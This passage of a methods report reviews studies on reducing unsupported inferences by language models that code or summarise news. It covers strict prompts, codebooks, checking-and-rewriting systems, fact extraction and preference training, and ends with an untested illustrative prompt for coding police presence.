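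The strict prompt increased missed facts more when texts were very long. When the text filled GPT-5 Mini's 272,000-token limit, the prompt lowered made-up answers from 27% to 10% but raised missed facts from 11% to 28%. Both changes are 17 percentage points, so at this length the prompt reduces total errors only if more than half of the questions have no answer in the text. This is usually the case when coding articles for police presence. If 250 of 1,000 articles report police, total errors would fall from about 230 to 145 at these rates.

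News articles are far shorter than the texts in this test, all of which ran to more than 10,000 tokens, so the strict prompt would probably cause models to miss fewer facts. The benefit is less certain, because questions about fictional characters may not lead to the same kind of guessing as news does, such as inferring from a blocked road that police were present. Vectara instructs models not to infer, but several leading models still had hallucination rates above 10% in late 2025.

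### Counting only what is explicit

Researchers can also ban inference in their coding rules. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues did this in *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of US news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises some aspects of it, and they looked for seven, including racial disparities and public health failures. Their prompt instructed models to answer "no" if an article only implied a frame. The two human coders followed a similar rule.

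On 100 articles, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the final human labels with a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B. The human coders agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.57 at first and 0.84 after discussing their differences and recoding the disputed articles. The two open models produced many false positives despite the rule. Kunjar and colleagues do not report results for the same prompt without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown. The prompt also forced models to choose "yes" or "no" when uncertain, which may have encouraged guessing.

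The rule is probably easier to apply to concrete matters. Claude's kappa was 0.95 for the frame about racial disparities and the disease's name, but 0.42 for the one about epidemic preparedness. Readers can fairly easily tell whether an article discusses the name "monkeypox", but they can reasonably disagree about whether it explicitly debates preparedness. Judging whether police are present is closer to judging whether an article discusses the name.

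In one variant of the method, Llama also had to justify each answer and quote an example of any frame it found. Another run of the model then reviewed two such answers and made the final decision. Kunjar and colleagues found the gains from this and similar techniques too small to justify the extra work. The variant changed several things at once, so it doesn't show what the quotations contributed.

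In Al Ameen's test, models often attached accurate quotations that did not establish their answers. Requiring a quotation is therefore useful mainly because it gives a checker a specific sentence to assess. NotebookLM's lower hallucination rate in Hagar and colleagues' small test doesn't show that its citations helped.

### A fuller codebook

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a more detailed codebook helps. It gave a news text and the names of two actors to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked what one actor had done to the other. The models had to choose from 15 categories, such as threat, protest and aid.

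The codebook's categories depend on whether an action has taken place. It classes an announced hunger strike as a threat, an actual one as a protest, and the end of one as yielding. A similar rule could stop a model from recording the planned second march in Eastbrook as having happened.

The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all the categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

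| Guidance | Macro-F1 on 1,033 examples |
|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.457 |
| Names and short definitions | 0.574 |
| Full codebook, with examples and rules for difficult cases | 0.633 |
| Full codebook and step-by-step reasoning | 0.477 |
| Only the relevant parts of the full codebook | 0.588 |
| Earlier system based on entailment | 0.824 |

All four models did better with the full codebook than with short definitions. He and colleagues did not test the codebook's parts separately, so the gain could come mainly from the examples or from the rules. The scores also cover every kind of coding error, so they don't show how many unsupported inferences the codebook prevented.

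The earlier system did better than any of the prompts. It turns the codebook into statements, tests whether the news text entails them, and uses a decision tree to distinguish, for example, promised actions from those carried out. This method directly checks whether the text supports a category, but someone has to write the statements and build the tree for each codebook.

A higher score did not mean that the models followed the rules consistently. When the researchers reversed the order of the entries in the full codebook, 21.2% of the answers on a subset of 312 examples changed (about 66 answers). Accuracy stayed almost the same, going from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

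Coders could run both versions and review the articles on which the answers differ. This check might expose doubtful answers that repeated runs of the same prompt would miss, but it would not expose a fixed assumption that police are present.

### Checking and rewriting

Other systems try to correct a summary after a model has written it. Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes (2025), in *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries*, tested two, CoVe and RARR, on a set of 819 news summaries. The set's creators had made faulty versions by changing names and relationships in correct summaries. In both systems, a model writes questions to test the summary, answers them from a chosen body of evidence, and then rewrites the summary. Only RARR's prompts include worked examples.

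The researchers used GPT-4o mini for most of their tests and compared each rewritten summary with a correct one. An entailment classifier estimated the probability that the rewrite contradicted the correct summary and the probability that it neither entailed nor contradicted it.

| Evidence | RARR, contradiction | RARR, neither | CoVe, contradiction | CoVe, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 40% | 15% | 42% | 28% |
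| Bing search snippets | 35% | 16% | 35% | 28% |
| The original article | 19% | 34% | 18% | 39% |

Using the original article roughly halved the contradictions. But it also increased the share of "neither" results, which can mean that the rewritten summary has lost something the correct one contains. Some of this increase may be classifier error, because the classifier assigned "neither" more often than human raters did.

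The measure can't detect an unsupported addition. The classifier checks whether the rewritten summary entails the correct one, so a summary with every correct fact plus an unsupported claim that police attended would still pass. The planted errors were also mostly substitutions, which are easier to find than plausible additions because the article usually contradicts them.

Checking against the web can introduce new unsupported details. One summary described the media company Ozy as "thriving" when it was struggling. CoVe corrected this using Bing, but added that the company had shut down and its chairman had stepped down. Even if these details are true, they are not in the article, so a faithfulness check should use only the original article.

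*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that checks each claim in a summary against the article, Wikipedia and web search results. Two models rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1, and the system rewrites claims whose average rating is above 0.5. On 57 summaries with planted errors, the average probability of a contradiction fell only from 72% to 69%, and processing took about 60 seconds per summary. The system left all 43 correct summaries unchanged.

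The cut-off makes this system poorly suited to catching unsupported inferences. The models rate contradiction, so a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts has no clear place on the scale. If there is no evidence, the system assigns exactly 0.5 and leaves the claim alone. It also reads only the first 2,000 characters of the article, so it can miss support that comes later.

Human raters gave the corrected summaries an average of 4.08 out of 5 for factual reliability, compared with 3.72 for the originals. This gain is hard to reconcile with the small number of edits. If the system had changed five of the 50 rated summaries, those five would have had to improve by an average of 3.6 points. Xie and Ni do not report how many of the 50 it changed.

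A second pass that tests answers against strict rules can remove more errors, but in Dunivin and colleagues' study it also discarded a quarter of the valid answers for one code.

### Extracting the facts first

Another method is to have the model list the main facts before it writes a summary. *NTS-CoT* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build timelines from large collections of news articles. In a preliminary check, volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of summaries of single articles.

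The new method first asks Llama 3 8B what happened, who was involved, where and when it happened, and what the result was. The model then writes a summary from the article and its own answers. Later steps select the most important dates and combine summaries of the same event.

Three students compared the resulting timelines with those of an earlier system. They preferred the new method for faithfulness in 67.7% of 217 comparisons and for completeness in 54.4%. The completeness result is close enough to half that it could be due to chance, but it shows no obvious loss of detail. Lyu and colleagues do not report how many of the new summaries were unfaithful, so the results can't be compared with the original 28.6%. The extra steps make the method slower and more expensive to run.

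For example, the earlier system wrote that the Senate had voted to convict Bill Clinton at the end of his impeachment trial, while the new one correctly reported an acquittal. But the new system also claimed that the end of the trial had sparked "a media frenzy", which is not in the reference timeline. The comparison does not show whether the source articles mentioned it.

Some steps could encourage unsupported inference. The model has to give the result of each event, although an article may not report one. The Eastbrook item reports no response from the council, so a model might supply one. A "not stated" option would make this less likely.

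In a later step, the model infers causal links between summaries. In one case, it took a statement that a man named Saleh had arrived in the United States and added that he came for medical treatment. This addition is useful if an article gives that reason, but if the model only guessed it from two separate facts, it is the kind of error the method is meant to prevent.

### Training on faithful summaries

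Developers can also train a model to prefer faithful summaries. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, did this with small models from the Qwen2.5 family. For each source text, they paired a correct summary with a corrupted copy in which a model had replaced names and other details and added unsupported information. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. For one pair, the training tries to reduce this loss:

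loss = −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ is the change in the log probability of the correct summary since training began, and Δ₋ is the same change for the corrupted one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.5 here, scales the difference. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the correct summary becomes twice as likely and the corrupted one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.41.

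GPT-4o split the resulting summaries into statements and judged what share were faithful. It also rated their completeness from 1 to 5.

| Model size (parameters) | Faithful statements, original model | Trained on correct summaries only | Trained on pairs | Completeness, original → trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% | 2.57 → 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% | 3.22 → 3.20 |
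| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% | 3.30 → 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% | 3.30 → 3.80 |

Completeness stayed about the same or improved, so the models did not become more faithful by leaving things out. But in the larger models, using pairs no longer worked better than training on correct summaries alone.

The type of corruption also affected faithfulness. When the smallest model was trained on pairs in which only names and other details were wrong, 71% of its statements were faithful, slightly fewer than when it was trained without corrupted summaries. Adding a small amount of unsupported information raised the figure to 77%, while adding a lot left it at 71%. Subtle additions may therefore be better training examples than obvious ones, but this result comes from one very small model.

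Lakara and colleagues did not design the additions to be plausible, so a more direct approach would be to add one likely but unstated detail to each summary, such as police at a march. Their largest model has only 7 billion parameters, and Nie and colleagues also tested their step-level rewards only on small models, so neither study shows how much this kind of training would help the larger models that newsrooms use.

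### An improved prompt for police presence

The prompt below is an illustration based on these findings. It has not been tested as a whole.

> Does the article state whether police were at the event named below?
>
> Count public police officers, but not private or campus guards. An arrest at the event counts as police presence. A comment that police made elsewhere does not.
>
> Use only what the article says. Do not rely on what usually happens at such events.
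>
> 1. Quotation: Copy the passage that answers the question, word for word. If there is none, write "none".
> 2. Speaker: If the article attributes this information to someone, name them. Otherwise, write "reporter". If there is no quotation, write "none".
> 3. Answer: Choose one.
>    - STATED: The article, or someone it cites, says that police were at the event.
>    - NOT STATED: The article does not say whether police were there.
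>    - STATED ABSENT: The article, or someone it cites, says that no police were there.

For the Eastbrook item, the correct response is "none", "none" and NOT STATED. Unlike Lin and Zhang's printed prompts, this prompt separates articles that don't mention police from those that report that police were absent, and it makes the model look for evidence before answering.

| Part of the prompt | Evidence | How it could still fail |
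|---|---|---|
| Ban on inference | A similar instruction clearly reduced made-up answers for two of the four models that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested | The model may infer anyway, or overlook a brief mention of police |
| Definition of police presence | More detailed rules improved coding in the study by He and colleagues, but on a different task | The rules may not cover an unusual case, such as an off-duty officer |
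| Required quotation | Kunjar and colleagues tested one only together with other changes, with little gain | The quotation may be accurate but not answer the question |
| "Not stated" option | Ebrahimzadeh and Salili's strict prompt also allowed models to say they did not know, but they did not test this separately | The model may choose it too often |
| Quotation before the answer | None of these studies tested the order | The model may settle on an answer first and then look for a quotation to fit it |

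The model is most likely to fail by quoting a real sentence that doesn't establish its answer. It might quote the sentence about protesters blocking the main road and choose STATED, so a person or another model still has to judge whether the quoted sentence reports that police were present. A model could also make the opposite error, for example by reading "the march ended peacefully" as evidence that police were absent.

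To test the new prompt against the old one, researchers could run both on articles that report police at an event and on copies with every reference to their presence removed. The copies would also have to omit indirect evidence, such as a reference to arrests at the scene, because it would still support the answer that police were there. The comparison would show how many unsupported inferences the new prompt prevents and how many reported facts it causes the model to miss.
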